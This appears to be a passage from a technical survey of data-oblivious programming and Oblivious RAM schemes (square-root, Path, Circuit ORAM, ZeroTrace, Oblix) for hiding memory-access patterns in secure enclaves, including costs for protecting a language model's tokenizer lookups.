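Selection can replace a branch too. FreeSBee turns "if the secret is true, compute the square of *y*, otherwise its sine" into code that computes both every time and selects one. Branches that write to memory are harder to replace. FreeSBee sends the unwanted write to a dummy location, but Ganz and colleagues warn that this can leave traces in the cache. Where the real address is public and valid, it is safer to write there every time, putting back the old value if nothing should change.

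A table with many rows needs a linear scan, which repeats the selection for every row:

```
result = 0
for i = 0 to n − 1:
    mask = all ones if i equals the secret index, otherwise all zeros
    result = result OR (table[i] AND mask)
```

Every lookup reads all *n* rows in the same order. The method is simple and needs no randomness, but lookup time grows in proportion to the size of the table.

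Ganz and colleagues protected two lookup tables with code that reads one element from each cache line instead of every element. A 256-byte table fills four 64-byte lines, so this takes four reads instead of 256. The position read within each line depends on the secret, because one of the reads must fetch the element the program needs. The method therefore protects against a host that sees only which cache lines are accessed, but would fail against one that could see accesses to individual words.

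### Sorting on a fixed schedule

Sorting is useful in oblivious programs because it can bring related records together without revealing where they came from. Quicksort is unsuitable because it divides the items into those above and below a chosen value, which makes its memory accesses depend on the data.

Oblivious sorts use compare-and-swap. The program reads two items, computes a secret bit that shows whether they are in the wrong order, and uses selection to find the smaller and the larger. It then writes both back, even if they were already in order.

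Bitonic sort arranges these operations in a schedule that depends only on the number of items. The table follows it for two lists of four:

| Step | Positions compared | 7, 2, 9, 4 becomes | 1, 3, 5, 8 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 (larger to 2); 3 and 4 (larger to 3) | 2, 7, 9, 4 | 1, 3, 8, 5 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 (larger to 3); 2 and 4 (larger to 4) | 2, 4, 9, 7 | 1, 3, 8, 5 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 (larger to 2); 3 and 4 (larger to 4) | 2, 4, 7, 9 | 1, 3, 5, 8 |

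The second list was already in order. The program still puts it out of order in step 1 and sorts it again in step 3, because checking whether a list is sorted and stopping early would reveal whether it was.

Step 1 makes the first half rise and the second half fall. Step 2 compares each item with the one two places further on, which moves the two smallest items into the first half. Step 3 puts each half in order. For longer lists, the program first builds sorted runs of two, then merges them into runs of four, eight and so on. Merging into runs of 2^*j* items takes *j* steps, so a list of *n* = 2^*k* items takes 1 + 2 + … + *k* = *k*(*k* + 1)/2 steps. Each step makes *n*/2 comparisons, which gives

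comparisons = *n* × *k*(*k* + 1)/4.

That is 6 comparisons for four items, 24 for eight and about 110 million for 2^20 (roughly a million) items. Since *k* = log₂ *n*, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to *n* log² *n*, written O(*n* log² *n*). Ordinary sorts need about *n* log *n* comparisons, or 21 million for the million-item list, so the fixed schedule needs about five times as many.

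The AKS network, a faster oblivious sort from 1983, runs in O(*n* log *n*), but Allen and colleagues note that its constant factors are high. Ramachandran and Shi reach the same bound by shuffling the list obliviously and then running an ordinary comparison sort. This is safe because a comparison sort's memory accesses depend only on the items' relative order, which is random after a hidden shuffle, whatever the input was, as long as ties between equal items are broken. The sort must use only comparisons, because one that placed items according to their digits would reveal the digits.

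Bitonic sort nevertheless remains the version programmers commonly implement, according to Gu, Wang and colleagues in *Flexway O-Sort* (2025). They also note that the messaging app Signal already uses oblivious algorithms at large scale to find which of a user's contacts have accounts without learning the contacts.

Some tasks need less than a full sort. Compaction moves marked items to the front of a list, for example to separate real records from dummies. Sasy and colleagues' method compacts each half of the list, placing the right half's marked items so that they will line up behind the left half's, and then makes one pass of conditional swaps between the halves. For example, in the list (–, *a*, *b*, –), where *a* and *b* are marked, the left half becomes (*a*, –) and the right half becomes (–, *b*). The program then runs a conditional swap on positions 1 and 3 and another on positions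 2 and 4. The two operations look the same to an observer, but only the second exchanges its items, giving (*a*, *b*, –, –).

Their method takes O(*n* log *n*) time and compacted about 8.4 million 8-byte items in under 200 milliseconds, two to five times faster than the best earlier method. It does not reveal how many items were marked. But if the program then discards the dummies, the length of the remaining list reveals that count, which must then be treated as public.

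### Converting ordinary programs

Alam and Chen compared four ways of making an existing program oblivious, using Intel SGX on a desktop computer:

- Developers can rewrite the program by hand, using the building blocks above.
- A special compiler (a program that translates source code into processor instructions) can find the leaks and repair them.
- A converter can turn the program into a circuit, a fixed network of logic gates that runs in full for every input.
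- Developers can write the program for a framework that already handles the data obliviously.

They could not test the compiler approach, because they found no working open-source implementation of the published designs.

Programs rewritten by hand were generally the fastest, but their overhead varied greatly. Calculating the edit distance between two strings took about as long as in the unprotected version, because the ordinary algorithm already works through its table in a fixed order. Finding the shortest paths in a network was significantly slower but manageable. Sorting data in 1-kilobyte blocks took about ten times as long. A linear scan looked up array elements faster than ORAM only when the array was small.

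Circuits required no extra work from the developer but were several orders of magnitude slower than hand-written code. The SGX-MR framework was nearly as fast as hand-written code at counting words but slower at k-means, which groups data points around a few centres.

Alam and Chen also counted the lines of code that developers had to write:

| Program | Lines by hand (of which for obliviousness) | Leaking places to fix by hand | Lines with the framework (of which for obliviousness) |
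|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 58 (28) | 4 | Not tested |
| Shortest paths | 47 (15) | 1 | Not tested |
| Word count | 277 (21) | 6 | 22 (0) |
| K-means | 330 (24) | 4 | 58 (6) |

The extra code is short, partly because the count assumes a library of ready-made oblivious operations. The count also leaves out the time needed to find where the program leaks, which is probably the harder task in a large program such as a model server. The tests ran on one desktop machine with an early version of SGX, so the overheads are at best a rough guide to those of a confidential virtual machine on a server.

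### How compilers undo the work

Most programs are compiled with one of two general-purpose compilers, GCC or LLVM. Both guarantee that the compiled program computes the right results, but guarantee nothing about its timing or memory accesses. Geimer and Maurice note that neither lets a programmer mark data as secret. A compiler can therefore replace careful masking with a faster branch, because the program still computes the right results.

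Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, traced how this happens. One stage of LLVM recognizes the mask arithmetic as a choice between two values and replaces it with a general "select" operation. A later stage translates the select for a particular processor, sometimes into a conditional move, which is safe, and sometimes into a branch, which is not. In BearSSL, a cryptographic library, LLVM created a leak on ordinary Intel and AMD processors even though it used a conditional move. The instruction chose between two addresses rather than two values, and the program then read from the chosen address.

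The researchers tested eight cryptographic libraries on six types of processor, with many versions of both compilers. Of the 5,716 programs that compiled successfully, 7.5% contained at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 6.4% contained at least one memory access that did. The affected libraries included HACL*, whose developers had mathematically proved the source code free of these leaks.

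These percentages include old compilers and unusual settings, so they do not show the risk for a typical server. The Intel and AMD processors that run confidential virtual machines were among the less affected types. But specialists wrote these libraries with side channels in mind, and the developers of a tokenizer are unlikely to be as careful.

Linear scans look especially vulnerable. Geimer and Maurice describe a stage of LLVM that turns conditional moves inside loops back into branches when it expects the processor to predict the branch well. In a scan, the comparison fails for every row except one, so the branch would be very predictable. In their tests, turning off a few such stages with existing compiler settings removed all the leaks that the compilers had added to constant-time code, with little loss of speed. A later compiler version could introduce new leaks.

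Another remedy is to mark operations that the compiler must preserve. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a new select operation that LLVM would have to preserve through every stage of compilation and, on 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, translate into a conditional move. Until now, programmers have had to write such instructions by hand in assembly. The change was still under review in May 2026, when LLVM's *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection* (2026) recorded a failure in the feature's test.

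Researchers have also built compilers that are mathematically proven to keep constant-time source code constant-time. The project to do this for one of them, Bedrock2, took about 12 months, according to *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025). Such compilers support fewer languages and processors, and few developers use them.

FreeSBee, which builds on another verified compiler, CompCert, repairs programs automatically. Ganz and colleagues applied it to the decryption routine of an electronic door opener. In their simplest model of the processor, the routine took between 64,100 and 105,600 cycles before the repair, depending on the data, and always 200,100 afterwards. In a model where multiplication takes a variable time, the repaired routine still ranged from 63,800 to 69,600 cycles. These totals are lower because that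 model ignores memory delays. The repair removed the branch that depended on secret data but roughly doubled the worst-case running time, and it did not change the instructions whose timing varies.

Pornin (2025) argues in *Constant-Time Code* that constant-time coding is, or soon will be, infeasible in full generality. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that nobody should trust the source code alone. Developers can still inspect the instructions that the compiler produced.

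### What checking tools can establish

*DALC-CT* (2026) sorts the tools for this into statistical tests, dynamic analysis and formal analysis.

Statistical tests run a program many times and look for differences in duration. The tool dudect, for instance, checks whether two groups of inputs have significantly different timings. Such tests capture the behaviour of real hardware, but they are poor at detecting leaks to a malicious host, because reading row 1 and reading row 2 can take the same time while showing the host different addresses.

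Dynamic tools analyze a program as it runs. Some record the trace for several secrets and report any difference, which is how Schneider and colleagues found their leaks. They collected eight traces for each test and stress that the method can find leaks but cannot prove that none exist, since a rare input may take a path that no test covered. TIMECOP instead labels the secret as uninitialized memory and uses a debugging program to report where the secret influences timing. According to *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025), TIMECOP can miss leaks because it follows only the path that one run takes, and it can raise false alarms because it labels whole blocks of memory.

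Comparing traces works badly for programs that make random choices. An ORAM's trace differs between runs by design, so a simple comparison would always report a leak. Schneider and colleagues fixed the random numbers to keep their traces comparable, but this would not help with an ORAM, which may still access different locations for different items when the random numbers are the same. A tester would have to compare the distributions of traces over many runs.

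Formal tools, such as ct-verif for C programs, analyze all possible inputs at once, so their proofs cover cases that no test would reach. But a proof about source code does not cover what the compiler does afterwards, as HACL* showed. Sound formal tools also scale poorly and often raise false alarms, which is why Geimer and Maurice chose a dynamic tool for their 152 compiled programs.

Enclave researchers rarely check the compiled program. Qu and colleagues prove that TENNOR's algorithm is oblivious but explicitly do not claim that the program remains so after compiler optimization. Sasy and colleagues wrote a tool that examines every conditional jump in the compiled program and confirms that the values deciding it carry a "safe" label from the programmers. The tool does not check memory addresses, and it relies on the programmers to have applied the labels correctly.

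## Oblivious RAM

A linear scan hides a lookup completely, but finding one token in Llama 3.2's vocabulary this way requires reading all 128,256 entries. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) needs only a few hundred reads and writes. The program keeps moving the items it uses, so the addresses the host has already seen do not help it interpret the next request.

Goldreich and Ostrovsky posed the problem as one of software piracy in *Software Protection and Simulation on Oblivious RAMs* (1996), which combined work they had first published separately in 1987 and 1990. Later researchers mostly describe it in terms of cloud storage, where a trusted client with little memory keeps its data on an untrusted server in encrypted blocks of equal size. For an enclave, the client is the program and the server is the memory whose addresses the host can observe.

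### What the definition covers

Let *y* be a sequence of requests, each reading or writing one item, and let *A*(*y*) be the sequence of physical accesses that the ORAM makes to serve them. The ORAM is secure if, for any two sequences *y* and *z* of the same length, an observer cannot distinguish *A*(*y*) from *A*(*z*). It must also return the right data, except with negligible probability. In the terms used for data-oblivious programs, the number of requests is public and everything else about them is secret. The observer does not learn which item the program wants, when it last used that item, which items it uses together, or whether it is reading or writing.

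An ORAM does not hide the number or timing of requests. *Flat ORAM* (Haider and van Dijk, 2017) distinguishes what leaks through the timing of each access from what leaks through the program's total running time. A periodic ORAM removes the first leak by making accesses at fixed, public intervals whether or not the program needs them, but the total number of accesses still reveals when the program finished. In tokenizers, the number of table lookups also leaks information. It depends mostly on the prompt's length in bytes, but Lee and colleagues note that a small part of it depends on the content, so an ORAM alone does not hide everything about the text.

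Storing the items once in a secret random order does not hide repeated requests, because each item stays in the same place. A secret hash function has the same problem. Shi concludes in *Privacy*, a set of lecture notes on ORAM, that a program apparently has to move an item after using it.

### Square-root ORAM

Square-root ORAM relocates items in batches. It works as follows for a table of *N* items:

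1. The program adds √*N* dummy blocks to the *N* items, encrypts everything and arranges it in a secret random order. A secret key determines the order, so the program can calculate where any item is without keeping a list.
2. To serve a request, the program scans the whole stash, a buffer with room for √*N* items.
3. If the item is not in the stash, the program reads it from the main array. If the item is there, the program reads the next unused dummy from the main array instead.
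4. The program puts the item in the stash, with its new value if the request was a write.
5. After √*N* requests, the program returns the stash's contents to the main array and reshuffles it under a new key, using an oblivious sort.

Suppose the array holds four items and two dummies in the order *c*, dummy, *a*, *d*, dummy, *b*. If the program requests *a* and then *b*, it reads positions 3 and 6. If it requests *a* twice, it reads position 3 and then a dummy at position 2. Either way, the host sees reads at two different positions in an array whose order it doesn't know. The program never reads a position twice between reshuffles, so the host can't count repeats. The program has to reshuffle after √*N* requests because by then the stash is full, and a program that kept requesting one item would have nearly run out of dummies.

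Most of the work is in the reshuffle. For 128,256 items, √*N* is about 358, so a lookup scans 358 stash slots and reads one block of the main array. The bitonic sort explained earlier needs about 10 million compare-and-swap operations to reshuffle an array of this size (rounded up to 2^17 blocks). Spread over 358 requests, that is about 28,000 operations per request. Each operation reads two blocks and writes two, so a request averages about 112,000 block accesses for the reshuffle, slightly fewer than the linear scan's 128,256. A better shuffle would lower the average, but the work would still come in one long burst.

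### Path ORAM

Tree-based ORAMs avoid the large reshuffle by relocating one item at every request. The best known is Path ORAM, which Stefanov, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) present in 16 lines of pseudocode.

The server's memory is a binary tree. Each node is a bucket with room for *Z* blocks, and dummies fill the empty places. The client keeps a position map, which assigns every item to a random leaf, and a small stash. An item must always be either in the stash or somewhere on the path from the root to its assigned leaf. To serve a request, the program takes four steps:

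1. It looks up the item's leaf in the position map and immediately replaces it with a new leaf chosen at random.
2. It reads every bucket on the path to the old leaf and moves all the real blocks into the stash.
3. It returns the item, or changes its value if the request is a write.
4. It refills the same path from the leaf up to the root, placing each block from the stash as deep as that block's own assigned leaf allows. Blocks that do not fit stay in the stash.

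The program encrypts every block afresh as it writes it, dummies included, so the host can't tell which blocks have changed or moved.

Take a tree with leaves 1 to 4 and, to keep it small, one block per bucket. Leaves 1 and 2 hang from a left bucket, leaves 3 and 4 from a right bucket, and both of those hang from the root. The tree holds three items. Item *a* belongs to leaf 3, *b* to leaf 4 and *c* to leaf 1. The program asks for *a* twice:

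| | Leaf assigned to *a* | Root | Left bucket | Right bucket | Leaves | Stash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | *c* | – | *b* | *a* in leaf 3 | – |
| After the first request | 2 | *a* | – | *b* | – | *c* |
| After the second request | 4 | *a* | *c* | *b* | – | – |

For the first request, the program draws leaf 2 as the new leaf for *a* and reads the path to leaf 3, which contains all three items. When it writes the path back, no item belongs in leaf 3. Item *b* can return to the right-hand bucket, which is also on the path to leaf 4. Items *a* and *c* now both belong in the left half of the tree, so the root is the only bucket on this path that can hold either of them. The root has room for one item, so *a* goes there and *c* stays in the stash.

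For the second request, the program draws leaf 4 and reads the path to leaf 2, where it finds *a* at the root. This path includes the left bucket, so the program can move *c* there from the stash.

The host has seen the program read the path to leaf 3 and then the path to leaf 2. The program drew leaf 2 at random during the first request and did not reveal it until the second. If the second request had been for *b*, the host would have seen the path to leaf 4, which the program had also drawn at random and not yet revealed. Each of the 16 possible pairs of leaves is equally likely whatever the program asks for. In a tree with 2^*L* leaves, every possible sequence of paths for *M* requests has probability (1/2^*L*)^*M*, so the sequence carries no information about which items the program requested.

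This argument depends on the program writing back only along the path it has just read. Putting *a* straight into leaf 2 would be simpler, but the host would see the write and, if the next request read the path to leaf 2, would guess that it was for the same item. Shi points out that even a write to an intermediate bucket on the new path would partly reveal which leaf is the new one.

The stash must not overflow, because the program would then lose data or have to stop. Stefanov and colleagues proved that with buckets of five blocks, the probability that more than *R* blocks are left in the stash after a given request is at most

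14 × 0.6002^*R*.

With room for 100 blocks, the probability that a request overflows the stash is below 10^−21, so the probability of an overflow in a billion requests is less than one in a trillion. The proof starts from an imaginary tree whose buckets have unlimited room. The real stash can exceed *R* blocks only if some group of *n* connected buckets, including the root, holds more than *nZ* + *R* blocks in the imaginary tree. The proof bounds the probability for each such group and adds up the bounds. The worst case is a program that requests every block exactly once, so requesting a few blocks repeatedly does not make overflow more likely. In experiments, buckets of four blocks were enough.

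For the vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the tree needs 2^17 leaves, so a path has 18 buckets, one at each level from 0 to 17. With four blocks per bucket, a request reads 72 blocks and writes 72. The total of 144 is about 890 times fewer than the linear scan reads. The number of blocks per request grows slowly with the size of the table. Haider and van Dijk put a path at 60 to 120 blocks for memories of several gigabytes. The tree needs more space than the table, with room for about a million blocks, eight times as many as the table holds. Stefanov and colleagues found in experiments that a tree one level shorter also works, which halves the space.

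### The position map

The count of 144 leaves out the position map, which has one entry for every item. For the vocabulary, the map holds 128,256 leaf numbers of 17 bits each, or about 273 kilobytes. A client with that much private memory could keep the map there. An enclave program has no such private memory, because the host can also observe accesses to the map, and the entry that the program reads identifies the item it wants. Scanning the whole map would hide which entry the program needs, but would bring back much of the work that the ORAM was meant to avoid.

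The usual solution is recursion. The program stores the position map in a second, smaller ORAM, stores that ORAM's map in a third, and continues until the last map is small enough to scan. Each map shrinks because one block holds many leaf numbers. *The Pyramid Scheme* (2017), which implemented ORAMs for SGX enclaves, fits up to 14 into a 64-byte block. At that density, and with four blocks per bucket throughout, the vocabulary needs the following:

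| Structure | Number of blocks it must hold | Buckets on a path | Blocks read and written per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tree, with the vocabulary entries | 128,256 | 18 | 144 |
| Tree with the leaf numbers for the main tree | 9,162 | 15 | 120 |
| Tree with the leaf numbers for the 9,162 blocks | 655 | 11 | 88 |
| Scanned list with the leaf numbers for the 655 blocks | 47 | None | 94 |

The program begins with the scanned list and works up the table. At each stage it reads the leaf number it needs and replaces it with a new one in the same access. The total is 446 blocks instead of 144, still nearly 300 times fewer than the linear scan.

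Recursion adds a smaller share of the work when items are larger. Vocabulary entries are short, so the map accounts for about two-thirds of the work. If each item were an 8,192-byte embedding vector, the main tree alone would move about 1.2 megabytes per request, and the 64-byte map blocks would add less than 2%. For this reason, Stefanov and colleagues use small blocks for the maps when the data blocks are large. Each request then moves O(log *N*) data blocks, provided each data block has at least on the order of log² *N* bits. If the data and map blocks are equally small, each request moves O(log² *N*) blocks.

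Recursion also makes the program wait, because it can't start on one tree until the lookup in the previous tree has returned the leaf number. In *Palermo*, Ye, Xia and colleagues (2024) simulated a processor with ORAM built into the hardware and 16 gigabytes of protected memory. The position map alone took up about 2 gigabytes, and Path ORAM turned each memory access into 576 on average. They found that Ring ORAM, a relative of Path ORAM that reads only one block from each bucket on a path, spent 64.1% of its time in the trees that held position maps.

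### Circuit ORAM

Path ORAM was designed for a client whose own memory accesses are private. Step 4 of its procedure decides which blocks in the stash go into which bucket. If the host can observe the addresses the program accesses during this step, it may learn which block the program has just used and where that block is going. Inside an enclave, the program therefore needs double obliviousness, meaning that its accesses to the stash and the position map must reveal no more than its accesses to the tree.

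A programmer could make step 4 oblivious by brute force. For each of the 72 places on the path, the program would examine every block that might go there, using masks to hide its choice. The path has room for 72 blocks and the stash for 100 more, so each request would take 72 × 172 = 12,384 examinations. Oblivious sorting would reduce the number, but the rearrangement would still require the most computation.

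Circuit ORAM keeps the tree, the position map and the stash, but changes eviction, the process of moving blocks from the stash and the upper buckets down towards the leaves. The program reads the path to the item's old leaf, removes only that item, assigns it a new leaf and puts it in the stash. It then evicts along other paths, normally two per request, chosen by a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on the requests.

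One common schedule orders the evictions by counting up in binary and reversing the digits of each number. With four leaves, the count 00, 01, 10, 11 becomes 00, 10, 01, 11, so the evictions go to leaves 1, 3, 2 and 4, alternating between the two halves of the tree. *Succinct Oblivious RAM* (2018) uses the same order and notes that it spreads the evictions evenly. Each bucket *i* levels below the root is included once every 2^*i* evictions.

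The eviction itself is a single pass down the path, during which the program carries at most one block at a time. Suppose the path leads to leaf 2, the root holds *p*, which belongs to leaf 1, and the left bucket holds *q*, which belongs to leaf 2. Leaf 2 is empty. The program picks up *p* at the root, exchanges it for *q* at the left bucket, and puts *q* down in the leaf, so both blocks move one level deeper. Before picking up *p*, the program must check that *q* will make room for it, so it first plans the moves in two passes over the blocks' leaf numbers, one downwards and one upwards. All the passes visit the same places in the same order whatever the plan, and masks hide whether a given step moved a real block.

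Each Circuit ORAM request involves three paths in the tree instead of Path ORAM's one, so with four-block buckets it reads and writes 216 blocks instead of 72. But the program never has to rearrange many blocks in secret. Each step is a small fixed operation that needs only a constant amount of private memory, which the processor's registers can provide. The name comes from secure computation, in which several parties jointly run a program on data that none of them may see. They typically have to turn the program into a circuit, and no party can act as the trusted client. Wang, Huang and colleagues observed in *SCORAM* that the size of the ORAM's circuit matters more in that setting than the number of blocks it moves. An enclave program under observation is in a similar position because it must carry out every decision as a fixed series of operations.

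The change to eviction does not address the position map or searches of the stash. *O2N2* (2026), a vector search system, notes that standard Circuit ORAM keeps the position map and stash on the client's side and so is not doubly oblivious. Recursion can hide them but adds another logarithmic factor.

Even a suitable ORAM algorithm can leak secrets through its implementation. *The Pyramid Scheme* uses its own implementation of Circuit ORAM because the existing ones were built for simulations. Those programs hid which path they read but still branched on secrets, so an observer of their control flow could have learned the information that the tree was meant to hide.

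### How cheap an ORAM can be

Goldreich and Ostrovsky proved that, to hide requests to a memory of *n* blocks, an ORAM must make at least on the order of log *n* physical accesses per request, written Ω(log *n*). This holds even if all the requests are known in advance. The bound seemed to settle the question for two decades, until Boyle and Naor (2015), in *Is There an Oblivious RAM Lower Bound?*, pointed out two restrictions. The proof covers only ORAMs that move blocks whole, without encoding or combining them. It also assumes security against observers with unlimited computing power, whereas real systems rely on encryption that a strong enough computer could break. Boyle and Naor showed that removing the first restriction for requests known in advance would require a breakthrough on an old problem, the minimum size of circuits that sort.

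Larsen and Nielsen, in *Yes, There is an Oblivious RAM Lower Bound!* (2018), avoided that obstacle by considering online ORAMs, which have to remain secure when requests arrive one at a time. Most practical ORAMs are of this kind. Their bound permits any encoding of the data and assumes only computational security. If each of the *n* blocks has *r* bits and the client has *m* bits of private memory, the average overhead is at least

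Ω(log(*nr*/*m*)),

which comes to Ω(log *n*) unless the private memory is nearly as large as the data.

The proof derives the lower bound from the security requirement. Suppose a program writes random data to many items and then reads all of them back. During the second half, it must return to many of the physical locations it touched during the first half, because the data is stored there. The host can count these returns. If another sequence of requests of the same length produced far fewer, the host could tell the two apart, so every sequence must produce about as many, even one that never reads anything it has written. The same reasoning applies within each half, each quarter, and so on. Each return counts at only one scale, the one at which it and the previous visit to the same location fall in different halves. There are about log *n* scales, and each adds a number of returns proportional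 to the number of requests. At the smallest scales, the client could hold the data privately, which is why *m* appears in the formula.

The bound assumes that the server only stores and retrieves data. Some ORAMs achieve a lower overhead by having the server compute on the encrypted blocks, but an enclave's memory chips can't do such computation. A more relevant gap is that Larsen and Nielsen's proof applies only to programs that write, so it doesn't cover tables that never change, such as a tokenizer's vocabulary. The 1996 bound does cover read-only ORAM, but only under its own restrictions. In *Is there an Oblivious RAM Lower Bound for Online Reads?*, Weiss and Wichs examined whether a lower bound for reads holds without those restrictions.

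*OptORAMa*, by Asharov, Komargodski and colleagues, matched the bound up to a constant factor with a construction that averages O(log *N*) accesses per request and, unlike Path ORAM, doesn't need large blocks to do so. It belongs to the hierarchical family, which extends the square-root idea from one stash to a series of hash tables, each typically twice the size of the one before. For each request, the program looks in every table, making dummy lookups once it has found the item. It then moves the item to the smallest table. When a table fills up, the program merges it into the next and reshuffles, so an individual request can still trigger a large rebuild.

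### Why the best bound need not give the fastest program

The notation O(log *N*) leaves out constant factors, but these can determine which scheme is more efficient when *N* is the size of a vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, log₂ *N* is about 17, so a scheme that saves a factor of log *N* gains at most a factor of 17 and will be less efficient than the older scheme if its constant is 20 times higher. Wang and colleagues implemented several ORAMs and found that asymptotic analysis poorly predicted their performance in secure computation.

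Even an exact count of accesses can be a poor guide to running time. In the recursive example above, replacing the 47-block scan with another tree would reduce that part of the count from 94 blocks to 64. But the tree would add another round of eviction and another wait, whereas the scan reads neighbouring blocks in order, which processors do quickly. Ye and colleagues measured a larger effect of this kind in simulations, where Ring ORAM made 42% fewer memory accesses than Path ORAM but ran only about 10% faster. Ring ORAM spent 72.4% of its time waiting for one step to finish before the next could begin, and it used less than 30% of the available memory bandwidth.

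General-purpose ORAM also adds overhead for features that a particular program may not need. Qu and colleagues report much better performance from oblivious methods designed for a specific task. Lee and colleagues returned to square-root ORAM for the tokenizer, despite its poor asymptotic complexity, because the table never changes, so one copy can be reshuffled while others are used for lookups.

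## Running oblivious RAM inside an enclave

An ORAM client in an enclave needs double obliviousness because the host can observe accesses to the client's bookkeeping data as well as to the tree. Even the first step of a Path ORAM request, the position map lookup, can reveal most of the requested block's address.

If each leaf number in the vocabulary's position map takes four bytes, a cache line holds 16 of them. A host that sees which line the program reads can narrow the token to 16 candidates before the program accesses the tree.

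### Double obliviousness

The term comes from Mishra, Poddar and colleagues (2018), who built *Oblix*, a search index for SGX enclaves. For a sequence of requests *y*, let *E*(*y*) be the client's accesses to external memory and *I*(*y*) its accesses to its own memory. For any two sequences *y* and *z* of the same length, an observer must not be able to distinguish the pair (*E*(*y*), *I*(*y*)) from (*E*(*z*), *I*(*z*)).

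The definition has to compare pairs (*I*(*y*), *E*(*y*)) because checking each part separately would miss some leaks. Suppose the internal accesses reveal the new leaf that the program draws for an item. The leaf is random, so *I*(*y*) and *E*(*y*) each look the same for all requests. But a host that sees both would recognize the item's next use, when the program reads the path to that leaf.

Tinoco, Gao and Shi (2023) call the same idea strong obliviousness in *EnigMap*. They require it down to single words of memory, and for the instruction sequence as well as the data.

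### Closing the leaks in Path ORAM

Sasy, Gorbunov and Fletcher (2018), in *ZeroTrace*, built what they believed was the first oblivious memory controller on real secure hardware. They went through Path ORAM step by step and replaced each revealing access with a linear scan and conditional moves:

| Step | What a direct version would reveal | What ZeroTrace does |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the item's leaf and replace it | Which item the program wants | Passes over every entry of the position map and changes only one |
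| Fetch the path | Only the old leaf, which is random | Fetches the path openly |
| Move the path's blocks into the stash | Which places held real blocks | Tries every stash slot for every place on the path |
| Find the item in the stash | Where on the path the item was | Scans the whole stash |
| Refill the path | Where each block goes | Tries every stash slot for every place on the path |

An item's place on the path gives a clue to when the program last used it. After a request, the program can return an item only to a bucket on both its old path and its new one, and that bucket is often near the root. In the earlier example with four leaves, item *a* was at the root when the program asked for it a second time. A search that stopped as soon as it found the item would expose such repeated requests.

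The number of blocks in the stash also depends on the requests. ZeroTrace therefore gives the stash a fixed 90 slots and processes the empty ones like the full ones.

For the vocabulary's tree, this scanning takes about 207,000 rounds of instructions per request, before any work on the position map. A path has 72 places, so loading it takes 72 × 90 = 6,480 conditional block moves, and refilling it takes another 6,480. Each conditional move of a 1-kilobyte block takes 16 rounds. Sasy, Gorbunov and Fletcher wrote these operations in assembly and turned off compiler optimizations for them, so that a compiler could not undo their work.

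The fetch needs no protection because the host will see which path the program reads anyway, so ZeroTrace leaves fetching to ordinary code outside the enclave. The enclave encrypts the blocks and checks that nobody has altered them. This keeps the trusted program small and lets the operator speed up storage, for example by holding the top of the tree in memory and the rest on disk, without changing any code that users have to trust.

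### What the enclave saves, and a new risk

A remote client has to transfer every path over the network. With 1-kilobyte blocks and the same tree, it would download 72 kilobytes and upload another 72 to read one block, and each recursive position map would add a round trip. A client in an enclave moves the path only between the processor and the server's own memory or disk, so the network carries one encrypted request and one encrypted reply. Sasy, Gorbunov and Fletcher put the reduction in network traffic at more than a factor of ten for typical settings. An enclave can also serve many users from one store, whereas remote clients would have to share an up-to-date position map and stash.

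In exchange, users have to trust the enclave's hardware, and the host decides when the enclave runs. The host can stop the enclave at any moment and restart it from a saved copy. Suppose it restored the same copy twice and submitted one user's request the first time and another user's the second. The position map would be the same both times, so if the requests were for the same item, the program would read the same path. The host could therefore test whether the two users had asked for the same item.

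ZeroTrace prevents this by numbering the requests and binding each saved state to a number, so the enclave rejects a request whose number does not match the state. It also draws its random leaves from a seeded generator, so a host that replays the matching request on a saved state sees the same path as before and learns nothing new.

### What ZeroTrace's requests cost

Sasy, Gorbunov and Fletcher measured both Path ORAM and Circuit ORAM on a desktop computer with 10 million blocks. The times are in milliseconds per request:

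| | 8-byte blocks in memory | 1 KB blocks in memory | 8-byte blocks with disk | 1 KB blocks with disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path ORAM | 1.2 | 6.0 | 41.4 | 49.9 |
| Circuit ORAM | 1.3 | 3.4 | 133.8 | 140.8 |

Ten million 1-kilobyte blocks make a 10-gigabyte dataset, and the 8-byte blocks only 80 megabytes. (The paper's abstract gives the small blocks as four bytes.)

Circuit ORAM's simpler eviction made the work inside the enclave two to three times faster, and the scheme needed only 10 stash slots. But it moves three paths per request, and each crossing of the enclave's boundary adds a fixed delay of about 0.015 milliseconds. For small blocks, the crossings cancelled the gain. Circuit ORAM was faster overall above about 100 bytes per block, where moving blocks obliviously takes most of the time. With a hard disk, moving three paths made it far slower.

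A millisecond per lookup is slow for a program that makes hundreds of lookups per prompt. But these times come from old hardware, and they include recursion through several position maps and the time spent entering and leaving the enclave.

### Files and search

Programs that store data in files also leak information through the file system. *OBLIVIATE* (Ahmad, Kim and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with an insurance company's medical database in an SGX enclave. An encrypted file keeps its blocks in order, so the operating system can see from the position of each read which part of the file the program is accessing. Loading the whole file into the enclave hides those reads, but the operating system still sees page faults. Either way, it could learn which row and column a query concerned.

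Obliviate puts an ORAM file system in a separate enclave, and the application sends it encrypted requests through shared memory. The file system uses oblivious algorithms for the ORAM's own tables. It returns the data as soon as it finds them and rewrites the path afterwards, so the user doesn't wait for the slow part of Path ORAM. Throughput was two to eight times that of a conventional ORAM design, and programs ran 1.5 to 2 times slower than with an unprotected file system in enclave memory. SQLite and Lighttpd worked without changes.

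ORAM and file systems both fetch an item by its number or position, but a search starts from a key, such as a name or a phone number. To support such searches, Oblix stores a balanced search tree inside a Path ORAM. Each node of the search tree records the leaf numbers of its two children, so the program can find the next node as it descends and needs no separate position map. The depth of a search would reveal something about the key, so the program always makes as many ORAM requests as the deepest possible search needs. This is 1.44 log₂ *N* requests for *N* records, or about 35 for 16 million records.

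A search index can leak information in two more ways. The number of results can identify a query, but padding every answer to the longest possible length would be wasteful, so Oblix returns results in fixed-size pages, such as the top ten, and pads only to the page size. Caching can also leak information, because the program doesn't need to fetch a node that is already in the enclave's cache, and the host can infer from a missing fetch that the program used the node recently. Oblix makes a dummy fetch in such cases, unless the host could already have inferred that the node was in the cache.

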